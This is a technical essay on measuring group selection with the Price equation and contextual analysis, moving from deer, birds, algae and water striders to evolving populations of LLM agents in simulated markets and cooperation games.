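Price and Hamilton's definition has advantages, despite the trouble it causes with deer and giraffes. A fast herd does send more deer into the next generation than a slow one. The definition also respects a principle that the American geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 and that Okasha calls virtually axiomatic: selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level. Unlike contextual analysis, it does not depend on correctly modelling how fitness varies with the trait. For the six birds, whose fitness was not linear in beak size, the group term in contextual analysis was four times as large as the one in the Price partition.

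Gardner also defines group selection as a between-group covariance, but uses the average of the members' genetic values as the group trait. An individual's genetic value is the heritable part of its trait, so a herd that was fast only because it had eaten well would show no group selection for speed. Gardner defines fitness as the number of offspring an individual can expect, so lucky escapes do not count.

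Gardner also sorts individuals into classes that differ in quality for reasons other than their genes, such as deer on good and poor pasture. He analyses each class separately, giving more weight to classes expected to contribute more genes to the distant future. If several herds lived on each kind of pasture, this would keep us from mistaking the effect of good grass for an advantage of fast herds. But it would not remove the by-product, because speed is heritable, herds on the same pasture still differ in how many fast deer they have, and the faster herds still leave more offspring.

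Gardner can at least agree with Williams that a fleet herd is not a group adaptation. In Gardner's account, a group is a unit of adaptation only if there is selection between groups and none within them. Fast deer leave more offspring than slow deer in the same herd, so we can say that group selection favours fast herds without saying that herds are designed for speed. This distinction works less well when the members of a group are identical. In colonies of identical algal cells, there is no selection within colonies, but the between-group term can still be large even if each cell would do just as well alone. These colonies would then meet both of Gardner's conditions.

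A definition of group selection based on unequal output can count groups whose members don't interact, but it can also leave out groups whose members do, if they belong to different classes. Gardner describes a parasitic wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the two siblings compete for food. Because the siblings belong to different classes, we have one covariance for the males and another for the females, and in general we can't combine these into a single covariance between the trait and the fitness of whole pairs. Gardner concludes that it is unclear whether group selection can occur here, except in the trivial sense that one wasp is a group of one.

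Requiring a group effect avoids both problems, because we ask only whether an individual would do better or worse in a different group. The most serious difficulty for this view arises when groups affect their members but all the groups do equally well.

### Soft selection

Suppose that every group has enough food for the same number of offspring, and its members compete for it. Biologists call this soft selection. Every group has the same fitness, but an individual's fitness depends on the other members of its group. Okasha gives an example with 50 organisms, half large and half small, in five groups of 10. Every group leaves 20 offspring, and the large organisms get more than an equal share.

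| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small members out of ten | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Offspring of each large member | 2.22 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Offspring of each small member | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Small organisms among the 20 offspring | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

Let z be 1 for small organisms and 0 for large ones. Small organisms are 25 of the 50 parents but only 29 of the 100 offspring, so their share falls by 0.21. If we divide fitness by its average, as Okasha does, the total covariance is also −0.21.

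Since all the groups have the same fitness, the Price between-group term is zero and the within-group term is −0.21. For contextual analysis, we also need the variance of Z, which is 0.10, and the average variance within groups, which is 0.15. This makes β1 equal to −0.21/0.15, or −1.4. The between-group slope is zero, so β2 is 1.4, and the contextual partition is

β1·Var(z) + β2·Var(Z) = −0.35 + 0.14 = −0.21

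On this account, being small is a disadvantage, but living among small organisms is an advantage. Group selection therefore favours small size even though no group does better than any other. The neighbour approach gives a similar result, with coefficients of −0.315 for an organism's own size and 0.105 for the size of its companions. The contextual result is not limited to Okasha's example. When groups have equal output, β2 always equals −β1, so the contextual group term is nonzero whenever the groups differ in average trait and there is net selection within them.

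Charles Goodnight and colleagues accepted this verdict in 1992. According to Thies and Watson, Goodnight and colleagues count soft selection as group selection because an individual's fitness depends on the trait of its group. Most researchers who have considered the problem seem to disagree, including Sober and Wilson. In 2004, Okasha sided with contextual analysis and proposed limiting Lewontin's principle to MLS2, where a group's fitness is the number of groups it produces. He argued that in MLS1 it is not obvious that group selection requires groups to differ in fitness, since that is the point in dispute. But Bourrat reports that by his 2006 book, Okasha thought the Price equation, not contextual analysis, gave the right answer for soft selection.

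The contextual group term measures a real effect. If every group had the same composition, Var(Z) would be zero and the contextual formula would give a change of −0.35. The other 0.14 is how much differences between the groups protect small organisms, if the coefficients stay the same. If all the large organisms lived in some groups and all the small ones in others, the share of small organisms would not change at all. We therefore can't predict the evolution of size without knowing which organisms live together. By Heisler and Damuth's standard, this makes soft selection quite different from wolves chasing individual deer, where the herds make no difference to the prediction.

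But protecting small organisms from competition is not the same as favouring some groups over others. Some biologists use "group selection" to explain how one group outcompetes another, which does not happen here. The figure of 0.14 is also doubtful as a measure of the protection. Group 3 is half large and half small organisms, and its share of small ones fell by 0.25. Five groups like it would have produced a change of −0.25, so the differences between the actual groups reduced the decline by only 0.04. The two figures disagree because a straight line fits these organisms badly, predicting −0.52 offspring for the small organism in group 1.

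### Bourrat's case against both methods

Bourrat argues that neither method correctly identifies the causes in soft selection. The between-group term may be zero because nothing distinguishes the groups, or because two effects cancel. Suppose that each deer leaves 2 + 2z − 2Z offspring, so that every herd averages two offspring per deer. This could happen because each herd has the same amount of grass and the fast deer get to it first. It could also happen because speed helps each deer to escape, but wolves prefer to attack herds with many fast deer, perhaps because such herds travel farther and are easier to find. The between-group term is zero in both cases, but in the second the wolves do select against fast herds, and the individual advantage of speed cancels this effect.

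Contextual analysis gives a group term of −2·Var(Z) in both cases. This seems right for the wolves but more questionable for the grass.

Bourrat objects that contextual analysis can break the rule that the same causes always have the same effects. He describes a population with three types of individual, black, grey and white, in which every group has the same total output. Two groups have the same average trait but different mixtures of types. Black individuals leave four offspring in the first group and five in the second, while white individuals leave two in the first and one in the second. In contextual analysis, black individuals in both groups have the same individual trait and the same group trait, so the model cannot explain why those in the second group leave more offspring.

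This is a good objection to using the average as the only group trait, but it applies to more than soft selection, since the bird example already showed that groups with the same average can differ in composition. The objection does not apply to Okasha's five groups, where there are only two types and every group has ten members, so the average determines the composition.

Bourrat's solution is a hierarchical linear model, which social scientists use when, for example, pupils in the same school share influences other than the ability of their classmates. In its simpler version, each group has its own starting level of fitness, which depends on a further factor, V:

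w = a + δV + β1·z − β1·Z + error

The coefficient δ measures the effect of V, which could be the variance of the trait in the group, the presence of a certain type of individual, or the amount of food available. Substituting this formula into the total covariance gives

Cov(w, z) = δ·Cov(V, z) + β1·Var(z) − β1·Var(Z)

Bourrat concludes that the groups have equal fitness because the effects of the individual trait, the group trait and V cancel out, not because group selection is absent.

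However, the simpler version can't account for Bourrat's own example. In that version, V adds the same amount to the fitness of everyone in a group, but in the example, black individuals have one more offspring in one group than in the other, while white individuals have one fewer. The example requires the more complex version, which Bourrat also describes, in which a trait's effect can differ between groups. Even that version doesn't specify what V is. If V is a difference in food supply, Bourrat acknowledges, then natural selection is not the only cause of the differences in reproduction. A biologist would need to identify V before concluding from the model that group selection had occurred.

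### Genes in organisms

Okasha also considers whether a test for group selection should work one level down, with an organism as the group and its two copies of a gene as the members. Philosophers call such a transfer frameshifting. Sober and Wilson accepted in 1994 that a general account of the levels of selection must allow it.

Contextual analysis does badly when we make the transfer. In the earlier example, where AA, AB and BB organisms leave 16, 12 and 8 gametes, it indicates no selection between organisms, although AA organisms are twice as fertile as BB organisms.

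For example, suppose that a quarter of the organisms are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB, and that z is 1 for A and 0 for B. We first consider unequal fertility and unfair meiosis separately, then combine them. Each cell of the table gives the part that the method assigns to selection between gene copies, followed by the part it assigns to selection between organisms.

| | Price partition | Contextual analysis |
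|---|---|---|
| Fertilities of 16, 12 and 8, with fair meiosis | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Every organism leaves 12 gametes, with AB organisms passing on A and B in the ratio 8:4 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and −0.5 |
| Fertilities of 16, 12 and 8, with the ratio 8:4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The Price partition assigns the effect of fertility to organisms and the effect of unfair meiosis to genes, and adds the two when both occur. In contextual analysis, unfair meiosis alone produces a group term of −0.5, for the same reason that soft selection produces one. This exactly cancels the 0.5 from fertility, but only because the AB organisms' fertility is midway between that of the other two genotypes and they pass on A and B in the ratio of 16 to 8.

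Such a coincidence would be rare among genes, but something similar could happen in a herd. Suppose that herds compete for grass, and a herd with average speed Z wins enough for 1 + 2Z offspring per deer. The members then compete for the herd's grass, and a deer with speed z gets 2(z − Z) offspring more than the herd's average, or fewer if it is slower than average. The sum is 1 + 2z, the fitness each deer had when wolves chased individuals. A deer's fitness again depends only on its own speed, but now faster herds take grass from slower ones.

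This matters for the view that group selection requires a group effect. If we moved a deer to a faster herd, it would share in more grass but face stronger competition, and it would have the same number of offspring. A supporter of contextual analysis can reply that the net effect is zero and that we can still predict evolution without knowing about herds. Both claims are true, but they leave out the contest between herds, which anyone studying group selection would want to know about. To show that the between-group term is a by-product, we therefore need to know both that fitness depends only on an individual's own trait and that no opposing effects of the group are cancelling each other.

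Bourrat replies differently to the problem of genes, arguing that genes and organisms belong to separate biological hierarchies, one running from genes to genotypes and the other from molecules to cells and organisms. Selection between genotypes then does not imply selection between organisms. He considers unfair meiosis a case of MLS2, to which these methods do not apply. That classification is hard to accept for the calculation above, where an organism's fitness is the average number of copies that its two gene copies leave and its trait is their average trait, as in any example of MLS1.

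### Two causal graphs with the same fitnesses

Thies and Watson conclude from such cases that neither method is always right. They divide an individual's fitness into an individual component and a group component. The group component contains effects that the group has on all its members equally, as when fast herds win more grass. If we measure the trait and fitness as deviations from their population averages, the contextual formula without its error term is w = β1·z + β2·Z, but we can divide it into these two components in more than one way.

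The causal graph behind contextual analysis has one arrow from the individual trait, z, to the individual component, β1·z, and another from the group trait, Z, to the group component, β2·Z. An individual's trait therefore adds the same amount to its fitness in any group.

The graph behind the Price partition has an extra arrow, from the group trait to the individual component, because an individual that competes with its companions does worse when they are strong competitors. The individual component is then β1·(z − Z), which adds up to zero in every group because some members gain only what others lose. The group component is (β1 + β2)·Z. The two components still add up to β1·z + β2·Z, so both graphs predict the same fitness for everyone. We could not tell which graph was correct even from perfect data on traits and fitness in an undisturbed population.

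This explains why each method fails in different cases. When wolves chase deer one at a time, a deer's speed does not help it at its companions' expense, so the contextual graph is right and the Price between-group term overcounts. When the members of a group share a fixed amount of food, the Price graph is right and there is no group selection. The same is true of unfair meiosis, where one gene copy gains what the other loses. Thies and Watson agree with Goodnight that the group trait affects individuals under soft selection. But they place this effect in the individual component, because it changes each member's share of the group's offspring, not the total.

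The examples that count against contextual analysis therefore do not show that Price and Hamilton's reading is right in general. They all involve competition between members of the same group, which is missing when each deer's escape depends only on its own speed. Gardner could still define group selection as unequal output between groups, but that definition would not show that the herds contributed to the inequality.

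The main weakness of this approach is that a biologist must already have a good idea of how the group affects its members. Thies and Watson start by judging intuitively that some property of the group affects all its members alike, then ask which graph describes the rest. They acknowledge that the true structure may match neither graph.

### An experiment with water striders

Thies and Watson's main example is the water strider *Aquarius remigis*, a stream insect. Aggressive males get more matings than other males in the same patch of water, but females leave patches where males harass them, so a patch with many aggressive males has fewer females available to the males there. An earlier study by Omar Eldakar and colleagues measured group selection in this species using contextual analysis because it controls for by-products. Thies and Watson object that the method controls for them correctly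 only if its causal graph is right.

They propose preventing the females from leaving, which blocks the known path from the group's average aggression to the group component but leaves any competition between males in place. If a male's fitness then no longer depends on how aggressive the other males in his patch are, the contextual graph is right; otherwise, the Price graph is more appropriate.

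Suppose that males in an open population have a fitness of 4 + 2z − 3Z, where z is a male's own aggression and Z is the average in his patch, both on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the contextual graph, the group component is −3Z. According to the Price graph, it is only −Z, because the other −2Z comes from competition. With the females confined, the contextual graph predicts a fitness of 4 + 2z and the Price graph predicts 4 + 2z − 2Z. A male moved from a peaceful patch to a very aggressive one would then lose no offspring according to the contextual graph and up to two according to the Price graph. If he lost only one, neither graph would be right, and about half the advantage of aggression would come at the expense of other males in the patch.

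There is some reason to expect competition. With the females confined, the contextual graph implies that average fitness in a patch is 4 + 2Z, so patches with more aggressive males produce more offspring from the same number of females. This is possible if aggression increases the number of eggs fertilised. But if the number of eggs limits the number of offspring, one male can father more only if others father fewer, and average fitness must be the same in every patch. Thies and Watson also suggest that the Price graph may be more plausible here.

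The experiment could still mislead us if confinement had other effects. Suppose that females lay fewer eggs when they can't escape harassment. A male's fitness would then depend on the other males' aggression even if males did not compete for females, and we might wrongly choose the Price graph. We could detect this by counting all the offspring in each patch, because reduced egg-laying lowers the total, while competition alone only changes how the offspring are divided among the males. Thies and Watson do not claim that such interventions are practical in every species, but researchers have already prevented female water striders from moving between patches.

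### Cases that may have no single answer

Both graphs assume that we can add an individual component to a group component. But suppose that a fast deer leaves three offspring if most of its herd is fast and one if most of its herd is slow, perhaps because it waits for slower companions, and that slow deer always leave one. A fast deer in a fast herd would lose both extra offspring if we either made it slow or moved it to a slow herd. Its own speed and its herd's speed are each necessary for the whole advantage, so there may be no fact about how much of the advantage is due to each.

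Contextual analysis will still produce an answer, but the answer depends on how common each kind of herd is. If half the herds have one fast deer out of four and half have three, β1 is 1, β2 is 2, and the group term is a third of the total. If three-quarters of the herds are the slower kind, β1 is 0.5, β2 is 2.5, and the group term is half the total. The formula 1 − z + 4zZ gives every deer's fitness exactly in both cases, but we still wouldn't know how to divide its last term between the deer and its herd. We could say that the herd matters, because a fast deer does better in a faster herd, but not what share of the selection was group selection.

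Bourrat raised a more general doubt in 2024, arguing that if selection acts separately at two levels, we should be able to change its strength at one level without changing it at the other. In his earlier example, one group has traits of 1 and 2 and the other has traits of 2 and 3. If each individual instead leaves as many offspring as its trait value, the slope of relative fitness (fitness divided by its average) on the trait is 0.5 both within each group and between them. If the lower-trait member of the second group had a trait of 1 instead of 2 but still left two offspring, the slope within that group would fall to 0.25 and the slope between groups would rise to 1. As we saw, contextual analysis fails the same test.

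The test is demanding, because changing one member of a group always changes the group's average. If we gave the two members of the second group traits of 1 and 4, and they still left two and three offspring, the average would stay at 2.5. The within-group slope would fall to about 0.17, and the between-group slope would still be 0.5. Bourrat accepts that such compensating changes are possible but considers them too special to establish independence. We could also change the environment instead of the animals. If wolves that chase individual deer also began to avoid fast herds, every member of a fast herd would benefit equally, and the slope within herds would stay the same. The two measures may not be independent when we alter one individual, but they can still reflect causes that vary separately.

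### The equation as an accounting identity

If we can't determine which causal graph is right from data on traits and fitness, we can't determine it from the Price equation either. Frank regards the equation as a minimal description of the change between two populations and says that any specific interpretation comes from additional assumptions. On this view, the between-group term for the deer is the correct value of a covariance and is neither right nor wrong about group selection. The mistake would be to infer from it that the herds affected their members.

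Frank (2026) develops this point in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* for many ways of dividing a change into parts. Suppose a herd grows from 10 deer to 12 while the number of fawns per deer rises from 2 to 3, so the total rises from 20 fawns to 36. If we hold fawns per deer at 2, herd growth accounts for 4 of the 16 extra fawns and the rise in fertility for 12. If we hold fawns per deer at 3 instead, herd growth accounts for 6 and the rise in fertility for 10. Both divisions add up exactly, so we can't choose between them on arithmetic alone.

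Frank does not conclude that we should stop looking for causes in such divisions. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher isolated natural selection by asking how average fitness would change if gene frequencies changed while each gene's average effect on fitness stayed constant. Frank considers this an early form of counterfactual analysis, which identifies a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But he thinks causal interpretation almost always has a subjective component, and notes that many biologists reject Fisher's choice of what to hold constant.

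Okasha and Otsuka also require causal assumptions before the equation's terms can be interpreted causally, but they put more weight on whether those assumptions are true. The two positions are largely compatible. We may be free to choose whether to hold a deer's speed or its herd's speed constant, but the answer then depends on how the wolves behave.

The accounting view defends the equation against the charge of error, but it also removes the usual reason for calling the between-group term "group selection". If the term is only a covariance, a positive value can't support the claim that group selection made a trait spread. Bourrat accepts that the equation is not in itself a causal claim, but he replies that biologists have used it to make causal claims about the levels of selection, so it is still important to show where those claims can fail.

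Martins and Nomura's review gives some idea of how common causal uses are. They classified the 94 studies they reviewed by main aim and by how the studies used decompositions, which divide a quantity such as fitness or evolutionary change into parts. The table shows the three main kinds of study.

| Main aim of the study | Studies | Mainly causal use | Mainly accounting or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
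| Explaining adaptations | 27 | 15 | 2 |
| Explaining evolutionary change | 33 | 20 | 1 |
| Both | 18 | 11 | 2 |

Of these 78 studies, 46 (59%) used a decomposition mainly to identify causes, and only five used one mainly for accounting. The others compared methods, had mixed uses or did not use a decomposition. Of the 16 studies that did not fit any of the three kinds, 14 mainly compared methods.

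We can't infer from this that 46 studies overcounted group selection. The review defines decomposition much more broadly than the Price partition, including contextual analysis and other ways of separating effects at different levels. A causal use may also be justified if a study has good evidence about how groups affect their members. One researcher made all the classifications, and the search covered only papers in two databases up to July 2025 that had "model" or a related word in the title or keywords. Finding out how often by-products have been mistaken for group selection would require checking, for each study that interpreted a between-group term causally, what evidence it had that groups affected their members.

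## Reading group selection from data on AI populations

It should be easier to find out whether groups affect their members with AI agents, because someone wrote the rules for which agents survive. These agents are usually large language models (LLMs), which are programs that are trained on text and can follow instructions and use tools. People who run many agents keep those that do well, drop those that do badly, and try altered copies of the successful ones. This is selection, so the Price equation applies, and anyone who sorts the agents into teams can calculate a between-group term.

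### Traits, fitness and groups among AI agents

An agent's behaviour depends largely on its base model (the trained network that produces its text) and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each task). The trait z can be any measurable feature of this behaviour, such as how often the agent answers correctly or how many tokens (short pieces of text) it uses per answer.

The agent's fitness w is the number of agents in the next round that come from it, including itself if it is still running. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, instead defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also counts how often an organisation uses a system and whether it spreads to new tasks. These measures can give different results, since a thousand customers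 may use an agent that nobody copies. Money and points affect fitness only through the copying rule, which may favour just the top few agents.

A group could be a team working on one task, all the agents of one operator, or all the agents with the same base model. Teammates usually interact, but agents that share a base model may not. Those agents are also likely to behave alike, which increases the between-group share of selection even if the grouping has no effect. Sometimes a population has no separate groups, as in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where 50 agents play on networks. The neighbour approach suits such a population better than the Price partition.

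So far we have assumed that offspring inherit their parents' trait exactly. This assumption is rarely safe for AI populations, because people often alter a prompt when they copy it, and in Harris's model a program may design a successor little like itself. The transmission term, E(w·Δz), then has to stay in the equation alongside the two selection terms.

No published study seems to have applied the two-level Price partition to measurements of AI agents, though the field is so new that we could easily have missed one. Harris uses the one-level equation in a theoretical model. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the equation to learning in nested units, also in theory. Harré writes a two-level equation for firms that use AI but does not calculate its terms from data. The rules of some recent experiments are public, so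 we can still work out what a partition would show in them.

### A market in which agents work alone

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents used the same base model and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 for every token they produced. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round and had a language model rewrite that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rules or their results.

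In the market with fines, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over ten runs. In the market with token charges, it fell from 37% to 10%, while token use fell from 309 to 160 per answer. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a condition without selection, removing two agents at random each round and copying random survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful, which would be a transmission effect. Without this comparison, we might attribute all of the improvement in the market with fines to selection.

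An agent's balance depends only on its own answers and tokens. Its chance of being copied also depends on how its profit ranks among all twenty agents, but the cut-offs are the same for everyone. If we sorted these agents into teams, team membership would not affect any agent's balance or chance of being copied.

The partition would still usually produce a between-group term. In an invented round of the token market, two agents go bankrupt, which is about the average number. The five most profitable agents have an equal chance of being copied, so the expected number of copies is 0.4 for each. If survival counts as 1, fitness is 1.4 for these five, 1 for the thirteen in the middle and 0 for the two bankrupt agents. Suppose the trait is brevity, with z = 1 for the five, 0 for the thirteen and −1 for the two, and we sort the agents into four teams.

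| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity z of the five members | all 1 | all 0 | four 0, one −1 | four 0, one −1 |
| Group trait Z | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Group fitness W | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Covariance of w and z inside the team | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The between-group term is 0.12 and the within-group term is 0.08, so 60% of the selection appears to be between teams, even though the teams are only groupings in our table. Random teams of five would give an average share of about 16%, a little under the 1/n (here 20%) that we found for large populations.

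Contextual analysis also fails here. It gives β1 = 1 and β2 = −0.52, which wrongly suggests that brief teammates harm an agent. The cause is curvature, as with the birds. Moving from −1 to 0 adds 1 unit of fitness, but moving from 0 to 1 adds only 0.4. Rules based on bankruptcy and a top five create such unequal steps even when profit rises linearly with the trait.

Someone analysing the real data might well group agents by ancestry. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Belonging to a family brought no benefit beyond the prompt an agent inherited, even though this result looks like one family defeating the others.

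Pilgrim and colleagues describe the adaptation as a collective optimisation process that operates above the individual agent, meaning that the population changes although no agent is trying to change it. The description is fair, but the process is not group selection, because each run had only one population, which always contained twenty agents, and no population competed with another.

### A game in which tablemates matter

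In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game whose payoffs do depend on the group. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

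Two players at the same table face the same pool and the same risk, so the one who contributed less expects to keep more, unless the loss is certain. Selection within a table therefore favours low contributors. But players' contributions also decide whether the table reaches its target. One of the five models tested, Qwen3-235B, often contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Tables of six copies of another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, never missed the target. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the table reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

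In a group of six players who each contribute 20, everyone keeps 20. If one player contributes 18 instead, the pool stops at 118 and, with p at 0.9, that player expects 2.2 units and the others expect 2 each. A player who contributes 20 therefore expects ten times as much in the first group as in the second, with no change in its own behaviour, so the difference passes Sober's test for a group effect.

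If we treat expected payoff as fitness and partition these two tables, the between-group term is 1.50 and the within-group term is −0.03. The cross-level by-product, β1·Var(Z), is about −0.003. The between-group term is positive, as in the team example, but here it is almost entirely due to a real effect of the group.

Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their recorded games to calculate which models would spread if agents tended to imitate those that earned more. When the whole population was one table, the between-group term was zero, so nothing offset the advantage of contributing less, and imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its tablemates. At p = 0.9, tables filled in proportion to the models' long-run shares would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if all five models were equally common.

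In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, imitation instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch came with a population of only seven or eight agents, and our simplified example shows why. With six agents, the one that skips its last payment has an expected payoff of 2.2, and the others have 2. With seven, one agent sits out each game, so the others each play a sixth of their games without the skipping agent, and their expected payoff rises to 5. With 30, the others' expected payoff is about 17, while the skipping agent's is still 2.2.

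This does not make Gemini an altruist, because a player who completes the pool helps itself as well as its table. When a last payment of 2 units completes the pool, it raises that player's expected payoff from 2.2 to 20. The player falls behind only in comparison with its tablemates.

### Group size among 512 imitating users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit group selection more directly. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant built on one of three models and told to be either collective or selfish. The assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, users compared payoffs with a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible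 total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective users remained common in two of the games with groups of four. If half the users are collective, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only collective users, whereas a random group of 64 almost never does. All-collective groups earn more, which could make up for what collective users lose in mixed groups.

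The groups certainly affect their members, but I doubt that this explains the result. If imitation ignored payoffs, random changes of attitude would keep collective users at 50% on average. In the public goods game they were at 40%, so selection apparently worked against them, though less strongly than in large groups. In the common resource game they were slightly ahead. But 84% of users in that game had chosen Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and were almost evenly divided between its two attitudes, so imitation seems to have favoured the model much more than the attitude.

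The number of games per generation provides further evidence. Willis and colleagues note that playing few games preserves the luck of being in a good group, which multilevel selection needs, while playing many averages it out. Yet their results were not sensitive to this number.

Small groups also change what an individual gains from cooperating. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round, and one player has far more influence on three others than on 63. Partitioning the simulated payoffs would help to distinguish these explanations, but each assistant played with several groups, so we would have to treat each game separately.

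### A multilevel equation for firms

In Harré's two-level equation for firms, the trait is performance, and fitness is a group's ability to persist, grow and gain resources. Harré says "no causal presumptions are needed" because the equation contains only covariances.

The calculation requires no causal assumption, but an appendix describes a positive covariance as creating group-level selection pressure for good coordination and management, and that interpretation does require one. A division may perform well only because its agents would perform well anywhere, in which case copying its management would achieve nothing.

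Harré also proposes a longer equation with separate terms for selection among humans, selection among AI agents, and covariances between the fitness of one kind and the performance of the other. As written, this equation is not an identity. Suppose a single firm has one human with a performance of 1 and one AI agent with a performance of 3, and a year later it has one such human and three such agents. Average performance has risen from 2 to 2.5, but every term in the longer equation is zero because the firm is the only one and starts with only one human and one agent. The ordinary within-group term accounts for the whole increase, since it includes selection between humans and AI agents. Such an equation should presumably be able to describe a firm replacing people with AI.

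The case studies, which include trading firms and Amazon's scheduling software, are narratives without calculated covariances. Harré lists how to measure the human–AI terms as an open question. The framework may help researchers decide what to record, but it does not yet provide evidence of group selection.

### Trait hitchhiking is a one-level effect

A by-product is also easy to confuse with what *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls trait hitchhiking. The paper studies reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. The population is the set of possible answers to prompts, and an answer's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait hitchhikes if this reweighting makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly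 target it.

In a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each, Soubki and colleagues made the reward depend on a hidden quality. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with this quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The simulation involves two traits at a single level, like the colour and shape of Sober's marbles, whereas a cross-level by-product involves one trait measured at two levels.

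They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. When at least half the suggestions were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The one-level Price equation accounted closely for this change. This is a less clear case of hitchhiking, because following suggestions that are often right may itself have earned reward.

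The collapse of accuracy in Pilgrim's token market is a clearer example. The market charged only for tokens, and agents that used fewer tokens also made more mistakes, so accuracy would have collapsed with or without teams.

The reinforcement learning method that Soubki and colleagues used compares several answers to the same prompt, so answers can be grouped by prompt. If we treat all the possible answers to one prompt as a group, their probabilities add up to 1 before and after training. Every group therefore has an average fitness of 1, as under soft selection, and the between-group term is zero whatever the model learns.

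### Checking a suspected group effect

The AI studies do not propose a procedure for telling by-products from group effects. The checks below are inferred from the earlier examples of deer, birds and algae.

The easiest check is to read the rules for payoffs and copying. If an agent's payoff depends only on its own work, and copies can come from anywhere in the population, a between-group term is a by-product of individual selection. If replacements must come from the same team, every team stays the same size and selection is soft. An operator may also close or duplicate whole teams. Agents then share their team's fate even if they never interact, so the copying rule creates a group effect that we would miss by looking only at payoffs.

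When the rules are unavailable or too complicated, we can fit a regression that allows for nonlinear individual effects. In the invented token market, giving each of the three grades of brevity its own coefficient reduces β2 from −0.52 to zero. This works because agents of medium brevity appear in teams with different averages.

A stronger test is to reassign agents to teams at random. This is much easier than moving deer, because we can run the same agent in two teams at once and repeat each combination many times. Huynh and colleagues did something similar when they mixed every pair of models in different proportions. We should keep the tasks, tools and budgets the same when we change an agent's teammates, or the effect of easy tasks could look like an effect of good teammates, as the effect of the grass did for the deer. Even a team's name could matter, because an agent that favours its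 own group may behave differently once we tell it which group it belongs to. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) concerns this kind of favouritism.

We can also compare each agent's results in a team with its results when run alone, which are the counterfactual fitness that Shelton and Michod used for algae. In Pilgrim's market the two would be the same apart from chance. In the collective-risk game the answer depends on how we define playing alone, even though the games at the tables stay the same. If we keep the target of 120, which a single player with 40 units can never reach, the two tables in our example have group-specific selection of 1.50 in favour of contributing. If we reduce the target to a single player's share of 20, the figure becomes −1.25, because a player who contributes 20 now succeeds alone but fails at the second table.

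When an operator runs fleets of identical copies, a regression cannot separate β1 from β2, just as it cannot for colonies of identical cells, so it is essential to run agents alone or mix them. Averaged over all levels of risk, tables of six Qwen agents reached the target in 2% of games, and tables of six Gemini agents reached it in every game. To learn how a Gemini agent would do beside a Qwen agent, we have to look at the mixed tables.

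Identical copies of a language model may still behave differently because their output is partly random. This can mislead us if we measure behaviour on one set of tasks and payoffs on another. A copy that happened to be brief on Monday is no more likely than other copies in its fleet to be brief on Tuesday, so the within-fleet slope of Tuesday's payoff on Monday's brevity will be close to zero. Differences between fleets persist from day to day, so the regression will attribute nearly all of the effect of brevity to the fleet. Measuring behaviour and payoff on the same tasks avoids this error.

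### When a team is a unit of selection

A positive between-group term may help an operator forecast which kinds of agent will become common, but it doesn't show that anyone copied the teams as wholes or that the teams helped their members.

Whether the teams helped produce the outcome matters to anyone who wants to change it. Breaking up the teams in the invented token market would not make the agents more accurate, but a fine for wrong answers might. In the collective-risk game, changing the size of the population from which agents choose whom to imitate can change which model spreads.

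Suppose the operator of the token market now closes Team 4 and makes a second copy of Team 1. The between-group term rises from 0.12 to 0.30, and the within-group term falls to zero. Four agents of medium brevity in Team 4 disappear, while equally brief agents in Team 2 survive. We could now reasonably call the team a unit of selection and count its fitness in offspring teams, as in MLS2.

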